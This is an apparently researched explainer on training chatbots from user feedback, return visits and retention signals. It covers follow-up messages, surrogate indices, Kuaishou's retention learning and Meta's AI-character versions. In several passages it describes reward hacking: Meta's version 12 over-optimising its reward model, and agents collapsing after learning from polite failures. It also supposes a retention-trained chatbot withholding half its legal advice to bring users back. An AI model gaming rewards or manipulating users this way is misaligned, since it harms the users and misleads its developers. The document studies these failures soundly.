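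Here $h_{s,0}$ and $h_{s,1}$ are the activations before and after the feedback in conversation $s$. Adding a multiple of $v_u$ to the activations steers later answers towards that user's taste without retraining the model. Averaging should tend to cancel out corrections that apply to one task and keep repeated ones, such as a request for shorter letters. In tests with 40 simulated users, the best setting raised Qwen3-8B's rating by 241 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons against the unsteered model.

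### Credit for one step of a longer task

Follow-up messages can also help with credit assignment for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Between two messages from a customer, a service agent may look up an account, change a setting and ask a question. Ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards only the final result, so a useful question in a failed conversation is penalized as much as the mistake that caused the failure.

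Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, gave each stretch of work a score based on the customer's next reaction. Confirming a step, supplying information the agent had requested or closing the conversation counted as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counted as −1, and vague reactions as 0. The researchers compared several attempts at the same task and combined the two signals:

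$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}$$

They scaled each term against its group, as Feng and colleagues had done with emotions. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and at the second step two customers confirm and two object. A failed attempt scores −0.58 on outcome. An objection lowers the second step's total to −1.08, while a confirmation raises it to −0.08, so a confirmed step is penalized very little for the failed attempt.

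Across nine sets of customer-service tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% with a 14-billion-parameter model. The two sets of telecom tasks accounted for about 64% of the first gain and 97% of the second. Customers in those tasks operate their own phones and report what happened, so their replies give much more evidence of whether the last step worked than those of someone waiting for an airline to change a booking.

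In a single run with the smaller model, matching each reaction to the wrong stretch of work gave 33.9%, and random reactions gave 32.7%. Both scores were below the 34.7% from outcomes alone, so the gain depended on what the customer expressed and when. But the customers were simulated, and the simulator supplied a hidden label, such as "confirm" or "challenge", with every message. A company would have to infer these labels from text.

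*UserRL* (2025) found instead that scoring whole conversations worked better than making fine distinctions between turns. It tested this in eight training environments, mainly with simulated users. The two results are compatible if crediting each turn separately helps only where users can see the effect of the last step.

### Simulated users and polite ones

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from language models playing users.

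| Study | Use of follow-up messages | Source of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Sorting answers into good and bad | Real users |
| *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | Rewriting criticised answers | Real users |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Self-distillation | Real users; simulated ones for personal tastes |
| Jin and colleagues | Rewriting and filtering | Real users for chat; simulated ones for mathematics |
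| Li and colleagues | Selective updates | Real and simulated users, in separate experiments |
| Wang and colleagues | Steering towards one user's taste | Simulated users |
| Zhao and colleagues | Credit for each step | Simulated users |
| *Learning through Discernment* | Choosing which attempts to learn from | Simulated users |

Simulated users give more helpful feedback than real users. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, useful for diagnosis and possible to act on. It met all four criteria in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the gap, so results from simulations probably overstate what a company would gain from its own logs.

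Simulated users can also have habits that make their reactions less useful for training. *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) tested a small model that shopped for simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. A separate model, trained partly on real conversations, judged this from the customers' reactions. Some customers were polite even when they gave up. One who had asked for loafers and received nothing wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judge gave this the top score.

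Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, having learned from between one and three such failures. The collapsed models had mostly stopped buying anything, and their test scores fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100, compared with about 62 for a model trained on the true outcomes.

A later version of the judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, and scored the reaction only if they had. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups that it wrongly counted as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also recognised fewer genuine acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. For the first two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to the model trained on true outcomes, but they had little to learn from, and by day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22.

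The stricter judge could not help when customers did not know whether the agent had succeeded. In a customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, and some thanked the agent for failed attempts because they believed it had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but these failures made up 80% of the attempts the model learned from.

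## Training on return visits and retention

Developers could train a chatbot on return visits, or on retention over a week or a month, because these signals might reveal mistakes that users discover only after a conversation ends. For example, a customer may thank a service agent for a refund it never issued and find out only when the money fails to arrive. Video apps have trained their recommendation systems on these signals since at least 2023. Searches of research preprints on 6 December 2026 found no study that had trained a language model's own parameters on whether users return, although companies may do so without publishing.

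### The appeal of a late signal

One pleasing answer seldom decides whether someone keeps using a chatbot. A tenant may thank a chatbot for a letter that cites an invented law, but she decides whether to use the chatbot again after her landlord has replied. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), researchers asked people to judge a language model's answers immediately, then again after acting on them. Over two weeks, the early and late judgments differed most on trust and relevance. The study was exploratory, but users can hardly assess either quality before trying the advice.

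Retention data also covers every user, because the company's logs record whether each one comes back. Most users never click a heart, and self-distillation can't use conversations that users leave without replying.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but they did not train on retention. They warn that signals that are distant in time, or only loosely tied to particular responses, can be much harder to model.

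### How many users it takes

A newcomer may read 40 responses in the first week, but retention provides only one yes-or-no signal, days later, about whether that person came back. Much of what determines the result has nothing to do with the chatbot's answers. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a tool that managers use to rehearse difficult workplace conversations. Use rose to four times its average in the two weeks before review deadlines, and a manager who then stays away for months may have been entirely satisfied. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of nutrition chatbots, use declined in every group, regardless of which version people had. Holidays, price changes and the habit of opening an app over breakfast also affect who comes back.

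A standard rule gives the number of users a developer needs to see an effect through this noise. Suppose a share $p$ of users return and a change adds $d$ to that share. With $n$ users in each of two groups, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

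$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If a response lifts the return rate from 30.0% to 30.2%, then

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.002^2} = 840{,}000$$

users per group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number. No developer can show the tenant's letter to 840,000 people with the same landlord, so the evidence has to come from pooling responses that share some trait, such as ending with a question.

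By the same rule, detecting a change to the whole chatbot takes far fewer users. Suppose a new version improves all 40 of a newcomer's responses, and each improvement adds 0.2 points to the return rate. If the effects add up, the return rate rises by 8 points, and about 525 users per group are enough. Real effects won't add up so neatly, but return visits are still much better suited to judging a whole chatbot than a single answer.

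### Copying the outcome onto every response

The simplest way to train on retention ignores this difficulty:

1. Choose a window, such as the next day or days 8 to 14.
2. Label every response a user received 1 if that user came back in the window, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a reward model on these labels with binary cross-entropy.
4. Use its scores to select responses or to train the policy.

The method assumes that the other causes of a return are unrelated to the responses a user got. If that holds, good responses will be labeled 1 more often than bad ones, given enough users.

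Even where the assumption holds, the labels are extremely noisy. Suppose half of all responses are good, at random, and each good one adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the user returns. Among users with 40 responses, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of about 3.2, which changes the chance of a return by about 0.6 points. The yes/no outcome has a standard deviation of about 46 points, so the quality of the responses explains only about 0.02% of the variation in the labels. Still, if the developer already knew which responses were good, about 42,000 such users would be enough to confirm that they help, because each user contributes 40 responses to the comparison.

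In real logs, though, good and bad responses aren't randomly distributed across users. Programmers may use a chatbot every working day, while tenants may use it only to write to a landlord about a problem. Code would then mostly get the label 1 and letters the label 0, and the reward model would learn to recognise programmers. Best-of-N sampling removes part of this error, since all the candidates answer the same user, but a candidate that looks a little more like code could still score highest. Heavy users also contribute more labels, so someone with 400 responses counts ten times as much as someone with 40 unless the developer reweights the labels.

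One remedy is to compare each outcome with what the developer could have predicted beforehand:

$$A = y - \hat{p}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the user returned and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted chance of a return, based on the user's history before the conversation. A regular user with a predicted chance of 90% adds 0.1 by returning and subtracts 0.9 by staying away. An occasional user with a predicted chance of 20% adds 0.8 by returning. This removes much of the difference between programmers and tenants, but every response in the conversation still gets equal credit. Zhao and colleagues used customers' next reactions to get around the same problem in agents.

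*TRACE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long tasks, describes several ways of spreading a late reward over earlier steps. A common idea is to predict the final outcome after every step and to credit each step with the change in the prediction:

$$c_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$$

Suppose a model estimates the tenant's chance of returning at 30% when she arrives, 34% after the letter, 25% after the chatbot confuses her with her landlord, and 27% after it apologises. The three responses score +4, −9 and +2 points, which add up to the total change of −3. But if the letter cites an invented law, the estimate will not fall until she comes back to complain. The letter keeps its 4 points, and the drop is counted against whichever response came just before the complaint.

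Looking further ahead would catch the delayed harm, but it would also make it harder to isolate the effect of a single response. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a one-step change in the user's state misses delayed effects, while a long window mixes in the effects of later responses. It compromises by simulating a limited number of further turns after each response. This is feasible for a conversation about someone's feelings, but much less so when the outcome depends on a landlord's reply next week.

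### Predicting retention from early behaviour

Developers can avoid the wait by training on a forecast of retention. Economists have a method for making such forecasts, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed for policies whose results take years to appear. It combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. For a chatbot, it would work as follows:

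1. Take past users for whom the company knows the early behaviour $S$, the background $X$ (anything recorded before they met the chatbot) and the later retention $Y$.
2. Fit a model of average retention given the other two, $\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$. This is the surrogate index.
3. Assign new users at random to the old or the new chatbot and record their early behaviour.
4. Calculate the index for each new user and subtract the old chatbot's average from the new one's:

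$$\hat{\tau} = \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{new}} - \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose that in the old logs, each task a newcomer finishes in the first week is associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of being active a month later, and each message with a 0.1-point higher chance. A new version raises the averages by 0.3 tasks and 2 messages. The predicted gain in retention is $0.3 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ percentage points, which the developer can calculate after a week.

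The crucial condition is surrogacy, which requires that the change affect the outcome only through the early measures. Formally, once the developer knows a user's $S$ and $X$, knowing which chatbot the user had must not improve the prediction of $Y$. The relation between early behaviour and retention must also be the same among the new users as among the old ones.

Athey and colleagues use clicks on advertisements to illustrate a failure. Among informative advertisements, clicks probably correlate with purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product, so a forecast based on clicks alone predicts sales that don't happen. In the chatbot example, a version that ends every answer with a teaser might add 8 messages and no finished tasks. The index would again predict a gain of 0.8 points, even if no additional users came back.

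Chai's 30-day test contains a real failure of this kind. Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most retained the fewest users, so conversation length could not account for the whole effect on retention. Adding more early measures helps, because a change that artificially inflates one of them is less likely to inflate them all. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which should raise clicks much more than it raises time spent on the seller's website.

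The two datasets cannot be used to test whether surrogacy holds, since neither records both the version and the later outcome. The error is small if little of the effect bypasses the early measures. It is also small if those measures predict almost perfectly which version a user had, because the groups then hardly overlap. For a yes/no outcome such as retention, the researchers derive limits on the size of the error. For outcomes without a maximum or minimum, the data are compatible with an error of any size unless the analyst assumes a limit on the effect that bypasses the measures.

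They tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised experiment had followed 5,445 people there for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then predicted this effect using only the first few quarters of data from Riverside and an index fitted to 13,725 people in three other places.

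| Quarters of data used | If the early effect simply lasted (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the true effect, while the simple extrapolation was nearly double it. The index also reduced the standard error by 35%, which would otherwise take more than twice as many participants. With only one quarter of data, however, the index missed most of the effect. The early measures in this study included employment itself, so the closest counterpart for a chatbot would be visits in the first week. Hearts and message counts are less directly related to retention and would probably do worse.

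To turn such a forecast into training data, developers need to know which behaviours to reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures, chose them. The researchers studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, looking for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active. Given one user who did and one who did not, the model ranked the former higher 65% to 70% of the time.

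Several signals changed direction once the researchers allowed for how many pictures a person had seen. Clicking more than usual in a day was associated with lasting use, but users also click more on days when they see more pictures. When the researchers instead measured clicks per picture shown, a rate above the user's usual one was associated with less lasting use, while saving pictures and exploring related ones were still associated with more. A chatbot's trainers could misread message counts in the same way, and could check for this by comparing rates with each user's usual behaviour.

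Pinterest then trained its ranking models to predict the saves and similar actions that followed a recommendation in the same session, giving less credit to later ones. It also penalised pictures that users opened and left within a second. Wang and colleagues report better engagement and retention in live tests, but warn that a fixed set of proxies becomes outdated as users' interests change, so a company that trains on a forecast has to keep refitting it.

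### Treating the gap between visits as a cost

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained directly on return visits. It used reinforcement learning to train a policy that minimizes the time until the user next opens the app.

The policy does not pick videos directly. Eight existing models predict how a user will react to each candidate video, for example by liking it, commenting or watching for a long time. The app multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the six videos with the highest totals. At every request for more videos, the policy looks at the user's profile and recent behaviour and sets the eight weights, each between 0 and 4. When the user leaves and later comes back, the system records the gap $T$. The policy tries to minimise

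$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} T_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

so gaps of 10, 20 and 8 hours cost $10 + 19 + 7.2 = 36.2$.

A second network, the critic, handles credit assignment. It estimates the total future cost $Q$ of choosing weights $a$ in situation $s$, and training pushes each estimate towards the cost observed at that request plus the estimate for the next one:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma_t\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

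The cost $r_t$ is zero until the last request of a session, when it equals the gap before the next session. Over many rounds of training, the cost of a long absence spreads from the last request to earlier ones. Cai and colleagues set $\gamma_t$ to 1 within a session and apply the discount only between sessions. With a discount factor of 0.95 at every request, the gap would count for only 14% at the first of 40 requests. The method assumes that the policy's information about the user includes whatever matters for future visits, since the critic otherwise cannot tell whether an absence was due to a poor choice of videos or a busy week.

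The gaps between visits still depend mostly on habit and chance, so the researchers divided each gap by the gap predicted for that session. The prediction uses a cut-off that 60% of gaps fall below. Suppose the cut-off is 20 hours. If a model estimates that a regular user has an 80% chance of returning within that time, the predicted gap is $(1-0.8) \times 20 = 4$ hours, and an actual gap of 8 hours gives a ratio of 2. For an occasional user with a 20% chance, the predicted gap is 16 hours, and the same actual gap gives a ratio of 0.5. The researchers capped the ratio at 3 to keep one long holiday from having too much effect on training. Kuaishou also trained separate policies for very active and less active users to stop the active ones from dominating.

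In a simulator built from the app's logs, a basic version that considered later sessions brought users back after 1.96 days on average, compared with 2.00 for one that considered only the next gap. The full method reached 1.89. In the live test, the researchers compared it with a conventional search for good weights. After about 100 days the differences settled at these levels:

| Measure | Gain over the conventional method |
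|---|---|
| How often users opened the app | 0.450% |
| Daily active users | 0.2% |
| Next-day retention | 0.053% |
| Day-7 retention | 0.063% |

Cai and colleagues consider a retention gain of 0.01% statistically significant on a platform of this size. Few companies have enough users to detect a gain that small. If 60% of users returned the next day and the gains are relative, then by the sample-size rule, detecting the measured 0.053% gain in a single day's data would take about 38 million users per group, and detecting a 0.01% gain would take more than a billion.

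The test also doesn't isolate the effect of training on returns. The policy also received a reward for watch time, likes and comments, weighted equally with the retention signal, and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The live comparison changed both the learning method and the reward. Much of the improvement came in a sharp rise between days 80 and 100, which the researchers do not explain.

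### Separating impulse from lasting value

Kuaishou's method counts every quick return as good, but people also reopen an app on impulse and regret it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to use timing to distinguish impulsive returns from those that follow a useful session. They assume that a session that merely leaves people wanting more makes them much more likely to return, but only briefly, while a useful session keeps bringing them back for longer. The name comes from the psychological distinction between fast, impulsive decisions (System 1) and slow, deliberate ones (System 2).

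They describe a user's visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right]$$

where the sum runs over past visits $t'$. The base rate $\mu$ covers visits that no earlier session caused. Each session adds a fast-fading impulsive term and a slow-fading useful one. The $\alpha$s give the expected number of extra visits that each term triggers, and the $\beta$s give the speed at which they fade. The table uses the researchers' main simulation values, $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, with time in days and both $\alpha$s at 0.25.

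| Time since the session | Impulsive term (extra visits per day) | Useful term (extra visits per day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 12 hours | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 days | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Two sessions that trigger the same number of returns can therefore differ in timing, with one session's returns bunched within hours and the other's spread over days. To use this difference, a platform describes each session by the average features of its items, then finds the parameters that make the observed visit times most probable. These parameters include one set of preferences for the impulsive term and another for the useful term. The platform then ranks new items using only the preferences for the useful term.

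Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two terms if they fade at different speeds, the sessions are varied enough, and the content of a session does not depend on when the user came before. In simulations, the method recovered the hidden preferences and chose items of nearly the highest possible value. Ranking by both terms together, which stood in for ranking by ordinary engagement, lost almost half of that value when impulse and usefulness conflicted even slightly.

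Those simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the method has not yet been tested on real ones. It also needs a lot of data. The experiments used about 100,000 sessions or more to estimate one user's preferences, and 100,000 sessions would take 27 years at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, but this weakens the claim that the method can learn what each user values. They also leave out long-term addiction. The model would count a compulsion that lasts for months as usefulness, because it would fade slowly.

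Developers can use the decay rates without fitting the model. In the table, impulse accounts for about a sixth of the extra visits after one day and only 1% after two. A label that ignores returns in the first day or two should therefore reflect impulse less than next-day return does, but the later window also allows more time for outside events, such as holidays or dealings with a landlord, to affect whether users return.

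### From choosing videos to writing text

Many of these methods would work for a chatbot with little change, because they don't depend on what the product shows people. Developers can compare a user's return with that user's habits, keep heavy users from dominating the data, add up several gaps between visits instead of using only one, and test whether early behaviour is linked to lasting use.

A chatbot, however, chooses among far more options than Kuaishou's policy, which sets eight numbers per request. It picks from tens of thousands of possible tokens, hundreds of times in one letter, and whether the user returns a week later is very weak evidence about any of those choices. Evidence about a popular video also accumulates because the video reaches millions of people, whereas a chatbot may write a given letter only once. To learn from return visits, the developer has to describe responses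 by traits that recur, and any trait left out of the description gets no credit.

Users also steer a conversation much more than they steer a video feed. The tenant returns because her landlord has answered, and then asks about the answer. The chatbot's replies in that session therefore depend on why and when she came back, which violates the condition that Agarwal and colleagues need to separate their two terms. A video feed can also offer entertainment every evening, but the tenant has no reason to ask for another letter once she has her deposit back. A return-based reward would count her not returning as a failure, even though she got what she needed.

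A recommender can also only choose among existing videos, but a chatbot trained to increase return visits could write whatever brings people back. For example, it could give half of its legal advice and promise the rest for tomorrow.

Developers could reduce the problem by leaving the language model unchanged and using return visits only to set the weights on a few existing reward models, such as ones for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Kuaishou does much the same with its eight predictions. Best-of-N sampling would then pick the response with the highest weighted score. The policy would have to learn three weights instead of a whole way of writing, and it could do no worse than the worst weighting of the three scores.

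### The closest published attempts

*AIGP* (2026) aligns a language model with a predicted delayed outcome, but the model sets prices for an online shop rather than conversing. A separate estimator predicts the long-term value of each possible discount, and the researchers use its estimates to build pairs of better and worse decisions for training. They chose to look three steps ahead because looking one step ahead missed delayed effects of a price, while looking five steps ahead magnified errors about discounts that rarely appear in the logs. The estimates correlated highly with actual sales over the following 7 and 14 days. Choosing a discount is a much narrower task than writing a letter, and sales give a shop more to measure than a yes-or-no outcome.

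For chatbots, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, come closest. They used next-day retention to improve Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. They left the model's parameters alone and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Each cycle had four steps:

1. Run the current prompt with real users and collect thousands of conversations.
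2. Have AI agents analyse the conversations, look for patterns behind poor results and propose new prompts.
3. Test between one and three clinically reviewed proposals against the current prompt for about 48 hours.
4. Discard any that do worse on safety or flattery, then adopt the one with the largest gain in next-day retention, or keep the old prompt if none gains.

Seven of eight cycles produced a new prompt. Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in retention, but this overstates the improvement. Chance is likely to have inflated the winner's measured gain in each noisy comparison, and these errors accumulate over the cycles. To correct for this, the researchers shrank each gain towards the average of all the prompts tested, which reduced the total to 13.2%. Only two cycles showed a convincing gain on their own, although the uncertainty range for the combined gain excluded zero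 from the fifth cycle onwards.

Those weak individual results are unsurprising given the sample-size rule. A total gain of 13.2% over seven changes is about 1.8% each. If 30% of users returned the next day, a 1.8% gain would be 0.54 percentage points, and detecting it reliably would take about 115,000 users per group. Retention across the whole product rose by a similar 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

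The researchers chose retention over clinical questionnaires because the app logs it automatically, while questionnaires burden users, many of whom drop out before the last one. They also cite a study of Ash in which depression scores improved more among people who used it more.

Changing the prompt avoids most of the credit-assignment problem. Every response in a group comes from the same instructions, so the developer doesn't have to decide which response brought a user back. However, each test evaluates only one to three prompts, while reinforcement learning would need a score for every response. Meta also uses return visits as a coarse measure. Nie and colleagues judge new versions of its AI characters partly by how regularly users engage with them, but they use that measure in A/B tests rather than as the reward.

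## Correcting and combining noisy signals

Meta left return visits out of the reward for its AI characters but experimented with several other user signals. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the chatbot behind the characters between January 2024 and April 2025. Their main reward came from annotators' comparisons. They also modelled user behaviour, but concluded that reinforcement learning would exploit these models too easily, so they used them only to rank candidate responses for the training data. Other researchers try to correct the signals, mainly by allowing for satisfied users who never react.

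### How Meta built each version

Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed it. The deployed versions build on Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, in its 70-billion-parameter size. A typical round had six steps:

1. Sample recent conversations, removing private data and near-duplicates. At least 10% must be opening exchanges, and no single character may supply more than 3%.
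2. Have annotators pick the more engaging of two responses, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.
3. Train a preference model on the comparisons, and smaller models that predict user signals.
4. Generate several responses to each sampled message, select the best and train the chatbot to imitate them.
5. Run a short round of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, then reinforcement learning.
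6. Compare the result with the previous version, first using reward models and then in a seven-day A/B test.

Meta needed new data in every round because reward models quickly become less accurate on newer data. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched the annotators' choice 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only about 57% of the time on the next three batches. Recent messages were also more useful for training the chatbot. In an A/B test, training on messages sent to the latest version gave 10.6% more engagement depth than training on messages sent to earlier versions.

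### The five signals

Nie and colleagues trained a yes/no classifier for each of these signals:

| Signal | What counts | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The user sends another message within ten minutes | Yes |
| Love | The user reacts with a "love" emoji | No |
| Thumb up | The user reacts with a thumb up | Yes |
| Thumb down | The user reacts with a thumb down | No |
| Written feedback | The user writes a comment about the response | No |

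The researchers kept the continuation and thumbs-up classifiers because they were the most consistent. In a small study, both agreed closely with the preference model about which versions were better, and their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. Recommending them on this basis is strange, since users engaged less deeply with version 12 than with its predecessor. The two classifiers may share the mistakes of the preference model, which provides the main reward.

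### Four biases

Users give thumbs up, like hearts, late in an exchange. Suppose someone asks a chef character for dinner ideas, and the character asks what is in the fridge before suggesting a recipe. The user gives the thumbs up to the recipe, not to the question that led to it. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up classifier favoured wordy responses over clarifying questions, so a chatbot trained on it might send a long aubergine recipe without checking whether the user has any aubergines.

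Thumbs up also cluster at the friendly endings of conversations. Han and colleagues had the same problem with hearts. If the chef calls the user a natural talent and wishes them a good night, that message may get the thumbs up that the recipe deserved.

The share of responses that get a thumbs-up differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. Suppose the two types are equally common, and users give a thumbs-up to 2% of responses in role-play and 10% in image requests. A classifier that only recognises image requests will score a response that got a thumbs-up above one that didn't 68% of the time, counting ties as half. It could look moderately accurate in a test even if it has learned nothing about what makes a response good.

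Finally, the user's earlier mood affects the score. Someone who has just typed "you're hilarious" will probably write again whatever the chatbot says next. The classifiers gave such messages too much weight relative to the chatbot's response.

Conversation history can also affect the chatbot directly, even if the reward ignores it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from the chatbot's responses before the reward model scored them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot was imitating the style of earlier messages. Meta therefore had to clean up the training conversations as well as the reward.

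The errors in continuation and thumbs up partly oppose each other, which is a better reason to keep both signals than their agreement with the preference model, although the researchers don't give it. A clarifying question rarely gets a thumbs up but usually gets an answer, while a warm goodbye may get a thumbs up but ends the conversation. Adding the two scores should offset some of the error from late thumbs and friendly endings. It won't correct for the user's mood, since a cheerful user is more likely both to continue and to give a thumbs up.

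### Ranking instead of reinforcement learning

Meta addressed this by using the two classifiers only in step 4, the rejection sampling, as additional scores for ranking candidate responses. For each message, the researchers chose a suitable model from a family that included undeployed models with 405 billion parameters. They added that model's best response to the training set if its score passed a minimum.

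Comparing responses to the same message, as Chai's best-of-N sampling does, largely removes the effects of conversation type and earlier mood. The effects of late thumbs and friendly endings remain, because one response to a message may ask a question while another gives an answer, and one may say goodbye while another does not. Reinforcement learning can also compare responses to the same message, so such comparisons do not explain why ranking is safer.

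Ranking is safer than reinforcement learning mainly because it applies much less optimization pressure. If a model gives a response with probability $p$ and developers choose one of $k$ samples, they choose that response with probability at most $kp$. With eight samples, a trick that the model uses in 1 in 10,000 responses can appear in at most 8 in 10,000 selected responses. Reinforcement learning can reward the same trick over thousands of steps until it is common. Ranking in every round could also spread a trick, but annotators and an A/B test could catch it between rounds.

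The minimum score could reintroduce some of the bias, because image requests will pass more often than role-play if the thumb-up score counts towards the minimum. Nie and colleagues had a similar problem with the preference model when selecting difficult messages for reinforcement learning. Choosing those with the lowest average scores produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations scored systematically lower.

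The researchers chose messages whose responses varied widely in score, rather than messages with low average scores. If four responses to a message score −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9, the average is low, but the chatbot has little to learn from the differences. If they score −1, 0, 1 and 2, the average is higher, but the chatbot has more to learn because it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

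### The failure of version 12

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days, or similar periods, on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engage at all:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

where $n$ is the number of users in the group, $\bar{Y}_i$ is user $i$'s share of active periods and $S_i$ is that user's total engagement. Depth can fall even if nobody uses the chatbot less. If 50 users send 20 messages each and a new version attracts five more who send two each, the average drops from 20 to 18.4.

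The win rate is how often a reward model preferred the new version's response to the old version's. The researchers calculated it for messages from real users and for messages from internal testers. The margins in the table are approximate 95% intervals.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
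| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 50.3% | 55.7% |

On users' messages, version 12 had the highest win rate of any version, but its engagement depth fell by 2.9%. An influx of casual users can't explain the fall, since breadth hardly changed. The fall is only just statistically significant, but version 12 clearly brought none of the improvement that its 70.7% win rate seemed to predict.

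Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model could not judge reliably. They cite this failure as a reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning, but do not say how much those signals contributed to version 12's reward. The failure is therefore better evidence against optimising any reward too hard than against user signals in particular. They also mention excessive emojis, but by their own figures emojis appeared in 16.7% of version 12's responses, compared with 20.2% for version 10, so the problem can only have been the number per response.

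After this, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The researchers say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' messages and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well, so a strict ceiling would have rejected two of the three best versions.

The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. A win rate of 43.7% also means that, on internal messages, the reward model scored the old version higher more often than the new one. But both the gap rule and the ceiling rule are only guesses, because they rest on one failure.

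The successes are hard to credit to the reward alone. Version 9 added images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, as much as the whole gain shown in the table. Version 10 let the characters send pictures unprompted, and the researchers call this the main reason for its improvement. They count seven of eight versions as successes in both breadth and depth, but their table shows gains in both for only six. A week-long test cannot show whether any of the gains lasted.

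Some other abilities improved and others declined. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14.

### No reaction is not a dislike

Ranking limits the harm that a biased score can do, but it doesn't remove the bias. To correct the bias, developers have to work out what it means when a user doesn't react. Users may copy a factual answer they like into a document, but they rarely copy a joke they enjoy. A classifier that treats every uncopied response as a failure will therefore learn to rate jokes as bad.

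Researchers who work on recommendations have a simple correction, which divides each reaction by the chance that a satisfied user would react. Suppose users see a letter and a joke 1,000 times each and like them equally:

| | Letter | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 600 | 600 |
| Chance that a user who likes it copies it | 50% | 5% |
| Copies in the log | 300 | 30 |
| Copies divided by that chance | 600 | 600 |

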